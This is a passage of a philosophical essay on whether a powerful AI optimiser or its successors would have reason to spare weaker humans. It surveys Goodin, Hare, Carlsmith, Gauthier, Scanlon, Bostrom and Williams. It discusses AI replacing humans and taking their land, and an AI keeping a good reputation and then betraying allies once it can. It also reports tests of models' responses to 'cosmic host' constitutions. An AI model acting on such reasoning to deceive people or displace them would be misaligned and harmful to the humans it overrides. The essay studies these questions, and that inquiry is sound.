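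A rule that protects humans might have the same standing. An optimiser of joy and growth would then have a reason to spare the ten humans on the farmland without adding a special term for them to its sum. Whether it has that reason depends on what the agent gains from the rule and whether that gain lasts as the agent becomes more powerful.

### Fellow citizens and lifeguards

Philosophers have examined this kind of justification closely in debates about duties to compatriots. Most people think a government should look after its own citizens first, and a cosmopolitan, who gives a foreigner's good the same weight, has to explain why. Sidgwick thought his impartial principle already explained most special duties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, he argued that natural affection guides people to do good to those around them, that those people come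 to expect this help and suffer when it doesn't come, and that anyone who stifled such affection would have little benevolence left for others.

Robert Goodin, a political theorist, gave a more detailed account in the journal *Ethics* in 1988. He noticed that states treat their own citizens worse than foreigners in some ways. A state may conscript its citizens, dam their rivers or commandeer their trucks, but it may not do this to foreigners living abroad. If sharing a country made every duty stronger, the duty not to harm compatriots would be stronger too.

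Many states don't choose their members as they would if a nation were a club for mutual benefit, whose members accept burdens in return for help. Such a club ought to admit foreign workers who have contributed for years, and many states don't. It also ought to drop citizens born with disabilities so severe that they will always take out more than they put in. States keep these citizens, and Goodin expects most of us to think that a good thing.

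Goodin concludes that special duties are "distributed general duties". When a swimmer is drowning off a crowded beach, everyone there has a duty to help, but if they all swim out they will get in one another's way, and several people may drown. So the bathers do better to appoint a lifeguard. Hospital patients similarly do better with a doctor of their own than with a small fraction of every doctor's time. Goodin thinks national borders work the same way. Everybody has duties to everybody, and borders settle which officials carry them out for whom.

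An impartial agent dividing up duties toward weaker beings would have to make someone responsible for humans. Humans now look after themselves, because they know roughly what they want and no one else is available to do it, but a capable AI might one day do it better. Goodin allows a community to dismiss an incompetent lifeguard, but he thinks that until it does, others should not interfere unless the lifeguard is clearly and grossly incompetent. By that rule, an AI that could run human affairs slightly better would have no licence to intervene, though one that could run them a thousand times better might regard every human government as grossly incompetent.

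In that case humans could lose control of their affairs, but the argument would not justify letting them die. Similarly, a lifeguard who takes over responsibility for a group of swimmers may not let them drown in order to rescue a larger group at another beach.

Goodin's account also covers people whom nobody needs. A state remains responsible for its citizens whether or not they are useful. Stateless refugees are the responsibility of all states together, just as a hospital patient who was mistakenly not assigned a doctor is the responsibility of every doctor there. A state may press its own citizens' claims only on the presumption that everyone else has a protector too. If successors followed this rule, they could favour their own kind only after making sure that humans had a competent protector, even if humans contributed nothing to the successors' economy.

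The division-of-labour argument assumes a general duty owed to each person. An optimiser's only general duty is to maximise total good, and assigning that duty to somebody doesn't change its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a consequentialist who can give x units of good to a friend or x + 1 to a stranger should normally help the stranger. Likewise, an optimiser in charge of ten humans would give them up for a thousand successors. The division of labour can settle who should protect humans only if there is already another reason to protect them.

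*States of Risk* (2007) proposes mutual risk as the basis for favouring compatriots, in place of mutual benefit or shared-out duties. People in the same state are exposed to its abuses, to one another's political choices and to pressure to conform, which gives them reason to take one another's interests seriously. Someone could extend this idea to an optimiser that governs humans. Because it exposes them to enormous risks, it would owe their interests serious attention, and would owe more as its power grew. This would help humans because most practical reasons for restraint weaken as an agent gains power. But an optimiser will accept the extension only if it already accepts that putting people in danger creates an obligation to them.

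### Two levels of moral thinking

Goodin compares his scheme to the work of the British utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare, who distinguished two levels of moral thinking in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the *intuitive* level, people follow fairly simple principles they have learned to feel strongly about, such as not killing and not breaking promises. At the *critical* level, they work out which principles it would be best for people to have, and what to do when two principles conflict. For example, a parent at the bedside of a sick child should be thinking about the child, and can consider at a quieter time whether it is good for parents in general to be devoted to their children.

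Hare explained why people need both levels by describing two imaginary characters. The *archangel* has unlimited knowledge, thinks instantly and has no bias towards himself, so he can do all his moral thinking at the critical level. The *prole* can't think critically at all and must rely on principles picked up from others. Real people resemble both to different degrees, and Hare thought they should usually stick to good principles because they so easily talk themselves into exceptions.

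This is a poor defence against an optimiser. Each improvement brings the optimiser closer to being an archangel, so it needs the principles less, just as it would need Pettit's routines less.

Peter Railton offers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the agent having limited intelligence. He argues that a good consequentialist would cultivate real loyalty to friends, because friendship is valuable and someone who always calculated could not have friends. She would sometimes help a friend when helping a stranger would do slightly more good. Richard Arneson observes that on this view it can be right to form a disposition that will lead one to act wrongly. He sees no inconsistency in this, and he may be right. But an optimiser that could edit its own dispositions might cultivate loyalty to humans while this was useful and delete it when it needed their farmland.

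A rule will therefore last only if an agent can still endorse the reason for it after becoming very capable and examining the case closely. Four such reasons seem worth considering: the agent may be mistaken, other agents' wishes deserve respect, it could agree on terms with weaker beings, and it may one day be weak itself.

### Mistakes nobody can undo

An agent that plans to replace humans could be wrong about how well they live, whether the successors will feel anything, or what makes a life good. If it wrongly spares the humans, it can still replace them later, having lost only what the successors would have enjoyed in the meantime, but it can't bring back people it has wrongly killed.

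An agent that has a galaxy to fill and a billion years to enjoy it loses only about a millionth of the total by waiting a thousand years. The wait is worthwhile if the chance that a thousand years of further thought would keep the agent from ruining everything is greater than one in a million. On the farmland, where successors are ready to move in and there is little left to learn, the same delay would seem to be a very large loss.

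So far this is ordinary caution, which an optimiser could practise case by case. The agent needs a firm rule only if it has reason to distrust its own judgments. Suppose one in a thousand proposals to wipe out a population would make things better, and the agent judges 99 per cent of proposals correctly. Out of a thousand proposals, it will approve the good one and about ten bad ones, so it is wrong about ten out of eleven times when it concludes that a population should be wiped out.

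Even that may not justify the rule, because the agent also has to consider the stakes. If each happy being has welfare of 1 a year, replacing ten humans with a thousand successors adds 990 a year when the agent is right. If its ten mistakes replace happy humans with machines that feel nothing, they reduce welfare by 100 a year in total, and the agent still does better by trusting its own judgement. If the successors instead live in undetected misery, at −1 each, every mistake reduces welfare by 1,010 a year, and a rule against replacement does far better.

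If the agent's accuracy rises to 99.99 per cent, it approves ten good proposals and one bad one out of ten thousand. Even if the bad one produces a thousand miserable successors, the agent gains about 9,900 a year and loses 1,010. The rule then prevents more good than harm, so the protection disappears even though the agent's values haven't changed.

Humans could reply that an agent can be confident and still be wrong. It can check its predictions about bridges against many bridges, but it has no record of past replacements that turned out well. It might also share a blind spot with every other mind built the same way. These are good reasons for the agent to keep the rule much longer than it feels it needs to, and perhaps to let somebody else decide when to lift it, but they don't show that it should keep the rule forever.

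The rule also forbids only irreversible actions. If the optimiser could safely suspend the ten humans and revive them in perfect health whenever it changed its mind, the rule would let it take the farmland immediately. Anyone who thinks it would still be terrible to do this to ten people who had refused must appeal to something other than the risk of error.

The rule protects anything the agent might destroy and later wish it had kept, such as a person, a species of whale or the last speakers of a language. It gives humans no priority simply for being human, although a species with a written history and several thousand languages is unusually easy to misjudge.

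### Respect for agents with different values

Caution restrains an optimiser that doubts its calculations, but in *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) describes a restraint for agents that have no such doubts. Clippy is an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith points out that a powerful enough total utilitarian would act in much the same way, though it would make something other than paperclips, because living people are hardly ever the most efficient use of their atoms.

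Carlsmith thinks human ethics includes niceness, which neither of them has. By niceness he means giving other agents' preferences some weight of their own. If aliens don't want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, though not a conclusive one, even for someone who thinks their way of life rather pointless. Carlsmith rejects the extreme version, in which an agent only serves everybody's preferences, partly because some people's preferences are sadistic. The niceness he defends resembles the kindness to weak agents that Christiano hoped AIs might have, except that Carlsmith is mainly saying how an agent ought to behave.

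Liberal societies also set boundaries, dividing the world into areas in which different people decide, such as their bodies, homes and property. They discourage what Carlsmith calls meddling preferences, or preferences about what other people do within their own areas. He imagines kind, law-abiding humans who love paperclips and spend their money filling their garages with neatly sorted boxes of them. A liberal leaves them alone, as she would a neighbour who collects stamps, though a utilitarian may regret the waste.

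The ten humans on the farmland are in the same position as the paperclip lovers. The optimiser objects that they are using their own land to produce 10 when it could produce 1,000, not that they are hurting anybody. It could step in if they were torturing children in the barn, because owning the barn wouldn't give them a right to torture. Carlsmith notes that the usual excuse for crossing a boundary is that somebody behind it is violating someone else's boundary.

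His boundaries protect what people already have, but give much less protection to what nobody owns yet. He supposes that the paperclip lovers come to control most of the future's resources through honest work and fair dealing, while everyone else keeps a comfortable home. He would regard a galaxy of paperclips as a catastrophic waste, but he compares the contest for the galaxy to two countries racing to settle empty land rather than one invading the other. So his ethic would let successors have the galaxy if they got there fairly, but would not let them take the farmland people already have.

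A commenter on the essay, Roger Dearnaley, replied that utilitarianism already includes all this. He argued that a society's utility depends on what its members enjoy, which they know best. Most of them also want to do as they like in their own homes, so a utilitarian should promote that freedom too. A utilitarian who had counted everything would let the paperclip lovers have their paperclips, provided this didn't greatly reduce anyone else's utility.

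The outcome of the farmland case depends on that proviso. Dearnaley counts only a society's members, which excludes successors who don't yet exist, so his version may well protect the ten humans for now. Once a thousand successors live nearby and want the land, the humans' wish to be left alone is counted in the sum but outweighed, much as their refusals were under Voluntary Joyous Growth. Carlsmith's boundary, by contrast, is supposed to keep some questions out of the sum.

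Rules based on boundaries are also hard to apply. In another comment on Carlsmith's essay, the commenter tailcalled pointed out that somebody could mass-produce the simplest being whose boundaries count until nobody had room to do anything. The commenter also doubted that boundaries explain why parents may send a child to school but may not abuse her. Carlsmith admits that such questions are hard. He asks whether wild animals own their territory, and whether one may tax rich paperclip lovers to help poor staple lovers. An optimiser would need answers before it could determine what the ten humans were entitled to.

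The agent also needs a reason to care about weaker beings. If it values joy and growth, the premise test counts niceness as an additional value. Carlsmith also offers practical reasons for niceness. Secure boundaries save resources that people would otherwise spend on fighting, and tolerant societies attract talent, as when German scientists ended up working on the Manhattan Project instead of for the Nazis. He accepts that these benefits arise mostly between agents of roughly equal strength. He thinks humans and AIs may be evenly matched at crucial stages on the way to advanced AI, but he doesn't claim the balance will last.

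Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gave reasons in the comments to think the practical case for respecting boundaries might not hold for an AI. A human who wants allies has to charm them or share the gains, whereas an AI could simply run more copies of itself. An agent that cares only about the distant future can also keep a good reputation while that is useful and drop it once it can get away with it. In the long run, such an agent may get more of what it wants than one with sincere scruples. Byrnes took no firm position, but these considerations all suggest that the practical case for respecting boundaries weakens as humans come to need that protection more.

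Carlsmith extends his ethic beyond humans. He considers Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should do what all living humans would want if they knew more and thought better. He argues that if AIs with moral status already live among us by then, they should plausibly have a say too. On his view, excluding them because they aren't human would be speciesism, and excluding them because their values differ from ours would be a reason to exclude many humans as well.

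The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that humanity should keep its options open, because it can always share power with AIs later if long reflection shows that this is right, but it may not be able to take power back. This is the argument from irreversible mistakes, used this time against the newcomers. Carlsmith answered that a small team of programmers could use the same argument to keep power from the rest of humanity. Wei Dai replied that a team that refused to share would provoke conflict with everyone who distrusted it, and that small groups have a poor record of solving moral questions on their own. Both points are sensible, but they favour sharing power widely, and neither is a reason to share it only among humans.

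Carlsmith also suggests that humans should try to be agents whom aliens would not be afraid to create. This is close to a reversal test, and his ethic passes it because it protects any agent that has preferences and leaves others alone. He is open to including AIs that may not be conscious, which would make his ethic broader than most cosmopolitan systems.

### Terms that the weak could accept

Niceness depends on the generosity of the strong. Some philosophers have tried to do without generosity by asking what rules everyone would agree to.

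In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to show that being moral serves people's own interests even if they care nothing for one another. His *constrained maximisers* pass up chances to exploit partners whom they expect to do the same. They do better than exploiters because people can often tell the two apart and refuse to deal with exploiters. For Gauthier, morality consists roughly of the terms such agents would agree to if they bargained rationally, each knowing who he was and what he could offer.

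The ten humans have very little to offer. If the optimiser takes the farmland, it gets 1,000 a year. If it bargains and lets them stay, it gets the 10 they realise themselves, plus whatever their work is worth to it. Unless that work is worth more than 990 a year, the optimiser is better off without a bargain.

Gauthier limits what agents may do before they bargain. Under his *Lockean proviso*, nobody may improve his own position by making others worse off than they would have been without him. Clearing the farmland breaks this rule, since the ten would still be living there without the optimiser. But Gauthier imposes the proviso on agents who mean to cooperate with each other, and this optimiser has nothing to gain from cooperating. Goodin objects that nations, if they were mutual-benefit clubs, would have to expel members with severe disabilities. Here the same reasoning would exclude all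 of humanity.

Humans would do better to bargain early, while an AI still depends on people for its chips and electricity. Both sides could then gain from a deal in which humans help the AI grow and it promises to leave them the Earth. Gauthier thinks it is rational to keep such a promise even when the other side can no longer enforce it, because the deal was possible only for the kind of agent that keeps promises.

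The humans would have to be able to recognize that kind of agent. Byrnes remarks that very few people can act sincerely for years and then betray their allies the moment circumstances change, but that an AI might do so easily. Carl Shulman, who wrote about digital minds with Bostrom, suggested in reply that two AIs could jointly build a third to carry out their agreement, then gradually transfer their resources to it. Humans could try the same arrangement, but they would have to understand the third AI well enough to know whose interests it would serve. Such a bargain protects whoever had something to trade when the parties made it and anyone they insisted on including, so it would do nothing for chimpanzees if the humans insisted only on including humans.

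Under Scanlon's contractualism, which Finneron-Burns applied to extinction, someone with no bargaining power can still reasonably reject a principle. Each of the ten humans can therefore object to a principle that lets stronger agents kill people for their land, while successors who never exist can't object to one that forbids it.

If the successors already exist, the humans still have the stronger case, but only narrowly. Scanlon compares complaints one person at a time, and a successor from the cramped orbital station would gain 0.9 a year on the farmland, while a human would lose 1. If a successor stood to gain more than a human would lose, the humans would have to argue that being killed is worse than missing a benefit of the same size.

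Scanlon's test depends on the agent caring whether it can justify itself to others. He thought people have strong reason to want to live with one another on terms that nobody could reasonably reject. An optimiser of joy and growth may not want this, and no bargaining argument can make it do so without bringing back Gauthier's problem. The test also applies most naturally to beings who can weigh reasons. Scanlon considered letting trustees speak for those who can't, and assigned some of our reasons for not tormenting animals to another part of morality. Human adults easily qualify by today's standards, but a mind as far above us as we are above dogs might doubt that we understand its reasons well enough to reject them, and might offer us a trustee instead.

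Gauthier's bargain therefore protects those who are useful, and Scanlon's test protects anyone to whom an agent owes a justification. Neither principle refers specifically to humans. They differ most over people who aren't useful, who would need protection most.

### Precedent and the next successor

A strong agent may have reason to spare the weak because it could one day be the weaker party. If humanity's successors clear humans off the Earth because they can use it better, they accept a rule that would let others do the same to them. They can't be sure that nothing will ever surpass them, so they have reason to prefer a rule that lets predecessors stay, and to follow it themselves.

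The successors might have to give up very little to spare us. Suppose letting humans keep the solar system means giving up a billionth of a galaxy, and the successors stand to lose the whole galaxy if they are not spared themselves. They then come out ahead if sparing us raises their own chance of being spared by more than one in a billion. They would have to give up much more in the farmland case. Leaving the land to the humans means giving up 990 out of 1,000, and no one gives up 99 per cent of what they have to insure it.

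However, an optimiser of joy and growth should, by its own values, welcome being replaced by a better producer of them. It has reason to fear only a stronger agent with different values, such as one that wants paperclips. The argument for adopting rules that protect weaker beings works better for successors who want to go on living for their own sake, as most beings that plan their lives probably do.

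It is also unclear why the next, stronger agent should care how the last one behaved. Successors could build their own replacements with a firm rule to protect "whoever built you", which would not cover humans. Setting an example helps only if the stronger agent learns from examples, judges others by how they have treated those in their power, or reasons so similarly to the successors that it tends to choose as they did.

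An agent that knew it was the last in the line would have no such reason to spare anyone. The agent before it could work this out and would expect no mercy, so it would gain nothing by showing any, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier agent, including us. Only uncertainty prevents this, because as long as every agent thinks a stronger one may still come, each has some reason to uphold the rule.

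### The cosmic host

Even an AI that controlled a whole galaxy might not be the most powerful agent in existence. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that humanity is probably not alone, and that somewhere there is a *cosmic host*, an entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements prevail at the largest scale. The host might consist of ancient civilisations in a very large or infinite universe, whoever is running our simulation (if we live in one), or gods. Superintelligences that humans build may also join it.

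Such a host might have norms, as clubs and countries do, and Bostrom thinks we would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect them. Two of his everyday examples have different implications for humans. In one, you share a sleeping compartment on a train with passengers who all want the window open, and you ought to respect their wishes even if you are strong enough to impose your own. A superintelligence that behaved this way would leave weaker beings alone. In the other, you are a guest in somebody's house and should follow the house rules. A superintelligence that thought of itself as the owner of the house would expect humans to follow its rules.

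Bostrom lists several ways in which cosmic norms might conceivably weigh different parties, including giving more votes to civilisations that got there earlier, more votes to powerful civilisations, or one vote per joule of energy. The first is the closest he comes to a rule that protects predecessors, but he doesn't propose adopting it, and he warns against picking the scheme that suits us and insisting on it. That rule would favour humans only over their own successors, and any alien civilisation a million years older than ours would outrank us.

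His paper is mainly a warning to humans. He says that caring only about humans and other earthly beings, or insisting that our norms prevail at any cost, may be objectionable and unwise, much like selfishness or arrogance in an individual. He suspects that the host may want us to build superintelligence and would dislike delays that significantly raised the chance that we never would. A human clause that kept anyone from ever building successors might therefore break the norms that its drafters hoped would protect them.

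Bostrom observes that human wants are fairly easy to satisfy, since most people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. This helps us, because beings with such wants take few resources to accommodate. An optimiser that always seeks another galaxy is harder to accommodate, and Bostrom suggests that a hard maximising attitude may itself be wrong in anyone who hopes to join the host.

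The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows whether such norms exist or what they are. For the argument to work, powerful civilisations would have to exist, agree on norms, care what happens here, and leave us or our AIs some way of finding out what the norms are. If one civilisation is vastly stronger than the rest, the norms may just be its wishes, which would give us a reason to obey but probably not a moral one.

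Some discussion in 2026 has focused on how existing AI models react to such ideas. *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* measures how much models' answers to moral scenarios change when they are given a constitution that gives some credence to the cosmic host. ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that distant agents who reason alike should cooperate because each one's choice is evidence of what the others will do. That would let a precedent work without any contact between the parties. One of the constitutions leaves out both the cosmic material and human welfare, and keeps only reasoning about what policies or social contracts abstract agents might set.

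In early tests from the same line of work, GPT-5.1 generally chose the answers that reduced suffering, and Claude Opus 4.5 strongly favoured human welfare. A constitution that took the host seriously changed Gemini 3 Pro's answers more than those of the other two models. Because the tests measured how particular models respond to written principles in invented stories, they are some evidence that a designer can influence whether an AI puts humans ahead of supposed cosmic norms, but not evidence about whether it should.

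### Which weaker beings the rules would cover

These rules differ widely in how they treat beings other than humans, such as a hen. An agent worried about irreversible mistakes has a reason to keep chickens in existence, but a weaker reason to spare any particular hen, unless it suspects that it has badly underestimated her. Carlsmith's niceness gives weight to her preferences, if she has the right sort. Gauthier's account permits the bargainers to eat her. Scanlon's test covers her only if a trustee represents her.

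The rule about precedent also covers birds if it covers weak beings in general, or if it covers beings that came earlier, since birds were here long before humans. This is awkward for us, because a stronger agent could see how we treat those in our power just by looking at our farms and slaughterhouses. If we take the argument from precedent seriously, we have a reason to change that treatment before anyone stronger arrives.

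A rule that protects predecessors would not protect every weak being. Suppose the successors build a small AI with limited intelligence to run a lighthouse. The rule would not cover this AI, because it came after them, but it may have preferences, and someone may owe it a justification. A rule that protects only humans would also exclude it while covering a human born the same day, and none of the four reasons supports treating the two differently.

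Goodin's lifeguard example suggests how humans could get particular attention under a general rule. An impartial agent that adopted a rule to look after weaker beings would still have to divide the work. It might sensibly assign humans to an AI that had been trained on their books and had learned what they liked, and whales to an AI with different training. The first AI would then have a special duty to humans, much as a doctor has to the patients on her list.

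## Whether loyalty to humans needs an impartial justification

If a doctor's special duty to her patients comes from a division of labour, she would have no reason to keep the same patients if more people could be treated under another arrangement. Few parents think of their children this way. A father who feeds his daughter before a stranger's child doesn't think he is doing his share of a duty to all children, and he would be baffled if someone asked him to show that feeding her first improves the world.

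Some philosophers think humans may care about other humans in much the same way. If they are right, a human clause can be justified even though it doesn't follow from any impartial value.

### Williams and the human prejudice

The best-known defence of this view is *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture that the British philosopher Bernard Williams gave shortly before his death in 2003. Williams notes that Renaissance admirers of humanity and Martin Luther both assumed that human beings have a definite importance in the scheme of things. Luther thought humans were wretchedly fallen, but that their fall mattered enormously to God. Even someone who calls humans specks in a pitiless universe ranks them on a scale of cosmic importance, though very low. Williams denies that there is such a scale, because nobody occupies a cosmic point of view from which humans could be either significant or insignificant.

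Williams thinks people who put humans first need only mean that humans are more important *to us*. He thinks critics misread them as claiming that humans are more important, period.

Williams answers the objection that a racist could say the same about his race by looking at how racists have actually argued. Hardly any of them thought that "he's black" was a sufficient reason for anything. They either discriminated without explaining themselves or, when asked to explain, claimed that black people were less intelligent or less moral. Those claims were false, and people believed them because they helped sustain the system. People don't rationalize their concern for humans in this way. They openly support human rights, and when they hear that there are human beings in a burning building, they send help without asking what capacities those human beings have.

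Williams concedes that this doesn't clear the preference of being a prejudice, since a prejudice that lacks even a bad reason might just be a deeper one. He then asks what critics would use instead. Singer proposes personhood, which includes self-awareness, rationality and a sense of one's own future. But why should those properties count if being human does not? If they count because we value them, then being human should count too, since we also value human beings. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, Williams thinks the critics are again relying on a cosmic scale of value.

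Utilitarians often explain impartial concern by imagining an ideal observer who takes in everyone's suffering equally. Williams argues that anyone who felt all the world's pain as vividly as their own, even for a few seconds, would find it unbearable and would destroy the planet if they could. He concludes that our inability to care equally about all suffering is necessary for our sanity and not merely a bias.

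Williams ends the lecture by imagining aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much loyalty to one's own species is destabilising, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate with them on principle, and others resist under the slogan "Defend humanity". Williams then supposes that the aliens, who know our history well, conclude that things will never improve in this part of the universe until humans are gone. People who reason only from principles that any rational being could share might have to agree, and they couldn't be sure that any reluctance they felt wasn't "just another self-serving prejudice". Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

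The ten humans on the farmland are in nearly the same position, because the optimiser is well informed and isn't hostile to them. If Williams is right, they don't need an argument that the optimiser would accept. They already have the ethical idea of loyalty to their species, much as Basque separatists have the idea of loyalty to the Basques. People rarely state it, because no other creature on Earth could apply the same idea to its own species.

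### The honest racist and the impartial observer

Savulescu, whose principle about selecting children Shiller borrowed, points out in a long critique of the lecture that the history of racism could have gone differently. Racists could have treated race as a basic reason without lying about intelligence, and defenders of humanity could have offered bad rationalisations, such as the claim that humans have souls. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have in fact worked, and that a contingent fact about people can still be a deep one. This seems a fair reading of Williams. But a racist who dropped the lies and said only "they aren't my people" would be no better for being honest, and Grau's reply doesn't explain why someone who says the same about aliens is different.

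Williams gives part of an answer. He argues that anyone who thinks the only issue between men and women is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, because women can answer back. With cows, that is the only issue there could be. This distinguishes racism from our relations with animals, but not from favoring humans over successors, who could answer back too. Williams himself says that anyone who saw intelligent aliens only as creatures for us to treat well or badly would have seriously underestimated the problem.

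In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) also consider a version of the burning building case in which the human beings inside are permanently unconscious. They find it much less plausible that we would mobilise everything we had to save them. If a rescuer could save either one such human or a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person, they think she would have to save the extraterrestrial. They infer that in the original case people were responding to the thought that there were persons inside.

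Singer objects that the ideal observer takes in only suffering, when he has never thought that only suffering matters. He argues that an observer who also took in the world's pleasures would have to be an extreme pessimist to want to destroy it. Grau thinks the point survives, because the suffering would torment any observer who resembled a sane and decent person so badly that the pleasures would be little consolation. He compares Ivan's challenge in *The Brothers Karamazov*, which asks whether anyone would agree to make all mankind happy if it meant torturing one child to death. This may show that no human being could live as the observer does. It is weaker evidence that the observer's verdicts are wrong, since an optimiser could count the ten humans' fear without sharing it.

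The cosmopolitan doesn't seem to need a cosmic point of view either. The university teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* point out that people who judge that humans are *not* more important are also judging from a human point of view. That fits Soares's view that broad values are still somebody's values. Grau more or less agrees, saying that Williams has no real quarrel with someone who values sentience and rationality but not humanity as such, and that her values merely have no firmer foundation than his. So Williams gives people who feel loyal to humanity a reason not to be embarrassed by that feeling, but he doesn't show that people who lack it are mistaken.

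Singer answers Williams's final question by saying, "I'm on the side that does what is right." He finds it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge would see no alternative to removing our species, but he thinks that if this were so, we should set our tribal instincts aside. Savulescu says self-interest might rationally justify someone in refusing to die even where morality required them to die. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether people who accept only universal principles could justify resistance *morally*.

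Singer's answer, to side with whoever does what is right, could still favour the ten humans. It would if killing people who refuse to die is wrong, however much good would come of it. Williams tends to present the choice as loyalty or surrender, although he allows that principles shared with the aliens would not necessarily favour the collaborators. Resisters could appeal to a shared principle against such killing without mentioning their species.

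### Which humans, and how human

Savulescu's most persistent objection is that species membership is arbitrary. Being human, he says, only means being able to interbreed or having certain chromosomes, and neither matters morally in itself. He argues that if we discovered that half the population was made of silicon, we probably wouldn't care very much, and he takes this to show that species doesn't matter to us.

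Grau replies that the case discredits only the biological concept of a human being. People had the ordinary concept long before anyone knew about genes, and it would include the silicon half of the population. He draws on the philosopher Cora Diamond, who pointed out that we don't eat our dead. A corpse can't think, plan or suffer, so valuable capacities can't explain why people who eat cattle would be horrified to eat a human corpse. Diamond and Grau think practices like this show that "human being" is a moral idea in its own right. McMahan grants that the practice is hard to justify by looking at individuals' capacities, but asks whether that is a reason to doubt the method or the practice.

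Patrone (2013), in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’*, traces the disagreement to the questions each side asks. Many who favour enhancing human beings ask only about rights, duties, benefits and harms, whereas their opponents also want to ask what it means to be human. Someone who asks only the first kind of question will find Williams baffling. Patrone concludes that there is nothing obviously wrong with being a speciesist, a modest claim that is perhaps all the argument supports.

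The ordinary idea of a human being may answer the charge of arbitrariness, but it makes successors harder to exclude. If silicon neighbours count as human because they live as we do, so might artificial children who grow up in human families, speak human languages and mourn their grandparents. A summary of Williams's lecture in the blog post *Bernard Williams* (2013) ends by saying that we have to consider who might belong with "us". Someone who included the artificial children could think that humanity had survived the death of the last biological human. Only the narrower, biological concept, which Savulescu calls arbitrary, reliably distinguishes the ten humans from successors like these.

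### Loyalty as a relationship

Williams didn't try to derive loyalty to humans from anything more general, but others have. In a 1983 review of a book by the animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan, Nozick suggested that creatures of every species are entitled to favour their own kind to some degree (Milburn 2017, *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals*). This passes the naming test, since it would entitle dolphins or Martians to do the same. Milburn calls the argument poor and adds that Nozick knew it was. Fasel (2025), in *A Defence of the Species Membership Approach*, writes that a species-based theory need not put humans first, though he discusses how human rights might take priority for a time.

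Only some shared characteristics justify favouritism. Pugh and colleagues imagine someone on a pier who can save either two strangers or one other person. She may save the one if he is her brother, but merely being of the same race doesn't justify letting two people drown. Anyone who appeals to a relationship therefore has to explain why it is more like being siblings than like sharing a race. The philosopher John Cottingham proposed that a partiality is justified if most plausible accounts of a flourishing human life would include it, and he thought that racial partiality fails this test because people flourish more without it. Pugh and colleagues worry that the test would make racism acceptable if people had turned out to flourish more with it.

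In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) places species nearer to race than to parenthood. He accepts that being someone's parent gives a person special reasons, but notes that the relation between two members of a species isn't close or personal. It doesn't rest on shared values either, because some humans with severe cognitive impairments cannot share ours. That leaves genealogy, genetics or the capacity to interbreed. He also doubts that loyalty to the species does much good, because it benefits a fairly small number of severely impaired humans while encouraging people to treat the interests of an enormous number of animals as negligible.

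Pugh and colleagues think that a shared history is a better basis. Humans developed language, reasoning and culture only in the company of other humans. If a human and an alien are in the burning building, and both are persons, it seems plausible that a human rescuer may save the human. But they regard this as a weak reason that applies only after she has met her duties to persons of every kind. It may decide between one human and one successor. If ten humans and a thousand living successors need rescuing, and numbers matter, her duty is to save the successors, despite her loyalty to humans.

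It is also unclear who shares the history. Nobody alive today helped to invent language, and a newborn has taken part in none of the history. People living now belong to it because they inherit it. A machine that learned to think from human writing would also inherit much of it, so one might reasonably ask why only inheritance by descent should count.

However strong the relationship is, it gives reasons only to those in it, which philosophers call *agent-relative* reasons. McMahan illustrates this with Martians who can act morally. If a severely impaired human has a special claim because he is one of us, that gives the Martians no reason of their own to treat him better than an animal with similar capacities. They would have only an indirect reason, out of respect for the people who care about him, just as a visitor has a reason to be nice to someone's dog. The optimiser on the farmland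 is also outside the relationship, so it too would have only an indirect reason to give humans special treatment.

### Beings who could have been persons

A defender who wants to give the optimiser a reason to protect humans must point to something about humans that matters to everybody. One proposal is that each individual has the status of a typical member of its kind, so that even humans who will never reason share the status of those who do. McMahan tests this by supposing that the doctrine of original sin is true and that all humans deserve damnation unless they are saved, but that God made one woman without sin, who has never heard of Jesus. A just God would surely not send her to hell merely because members of her kind are typically sinful. If what is typical of a kind can't lower her status, it is hard to see why it should raise anyone else's.

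The American philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks that how much an individual matters morally depends partly on what it could have been. He calls this view *modal personism*, since "modal" refers to what is possible. For Kagan, a person is a being that is self-conscious and at least minimally rational. A *modal person* could have been a person but isn't one and cannot become one, as is the case for many adults with severe cognitive impairments. Kagan thinks that an equally bad pain matters more in a modal person than in an animal with the same mental capacities, because the animal could never have been a person. The view doesn't refer to species, and the reason it gives applies to anyone who can act on reasons, including optimisers.

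McMahan, in *On 'Modal Personism'*, calls Kagan's modal personism the best defence so far of the moral importance of being human, but argues against it. Kagan's definition of a modal person leaves out beings who can still become persons. A healthy newborn therefore isn't a modal person, while an infant born without cerebral hemispheres, whom Kagan thinks could have been a person, is one. McMahan finds it impossible to believe that the second infant has the higher status. Kagan could widen the definition to include potential persons, but a late foetus would then be closer to personhood than a severely impaired adult, and might count for more. The wider definition could also include ordinary dogs, which would have the same sort of potential if scientists learned to insert genes that slowly improved a dog's brain until it became a person after several years.

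McMahan also disputes which individuals could have been persons. He believes that each of us is essentially a being capable of consciousness. On this view, an infant who never had that capacity could not have been any of us, and most people whose severe impairments began before they became conscious would also fall outside the definition. Other critics ask why an unrealised possibility should matter. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism* casts doubt on whether Kagan can support his view with more than brute intuition, and *Moral Status, Luck, and Modal Capacities* (2021) identifies important difficulties with the most natural way of doing so.

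Loyalty to one's species and modal personism include different beings, and they address different agents:

| Being | Loyalty to one's species | Modal personism |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy human adult | Other humans may favour her | Everyone owes her the status of a person |
| Healthy newborn | Other humans may favour her | No extra status on Kagan's definition, some on the wider one |
| Severely impaired human adult | Other humans may favour him | Everyone owes him extra status, if he could have been a person |
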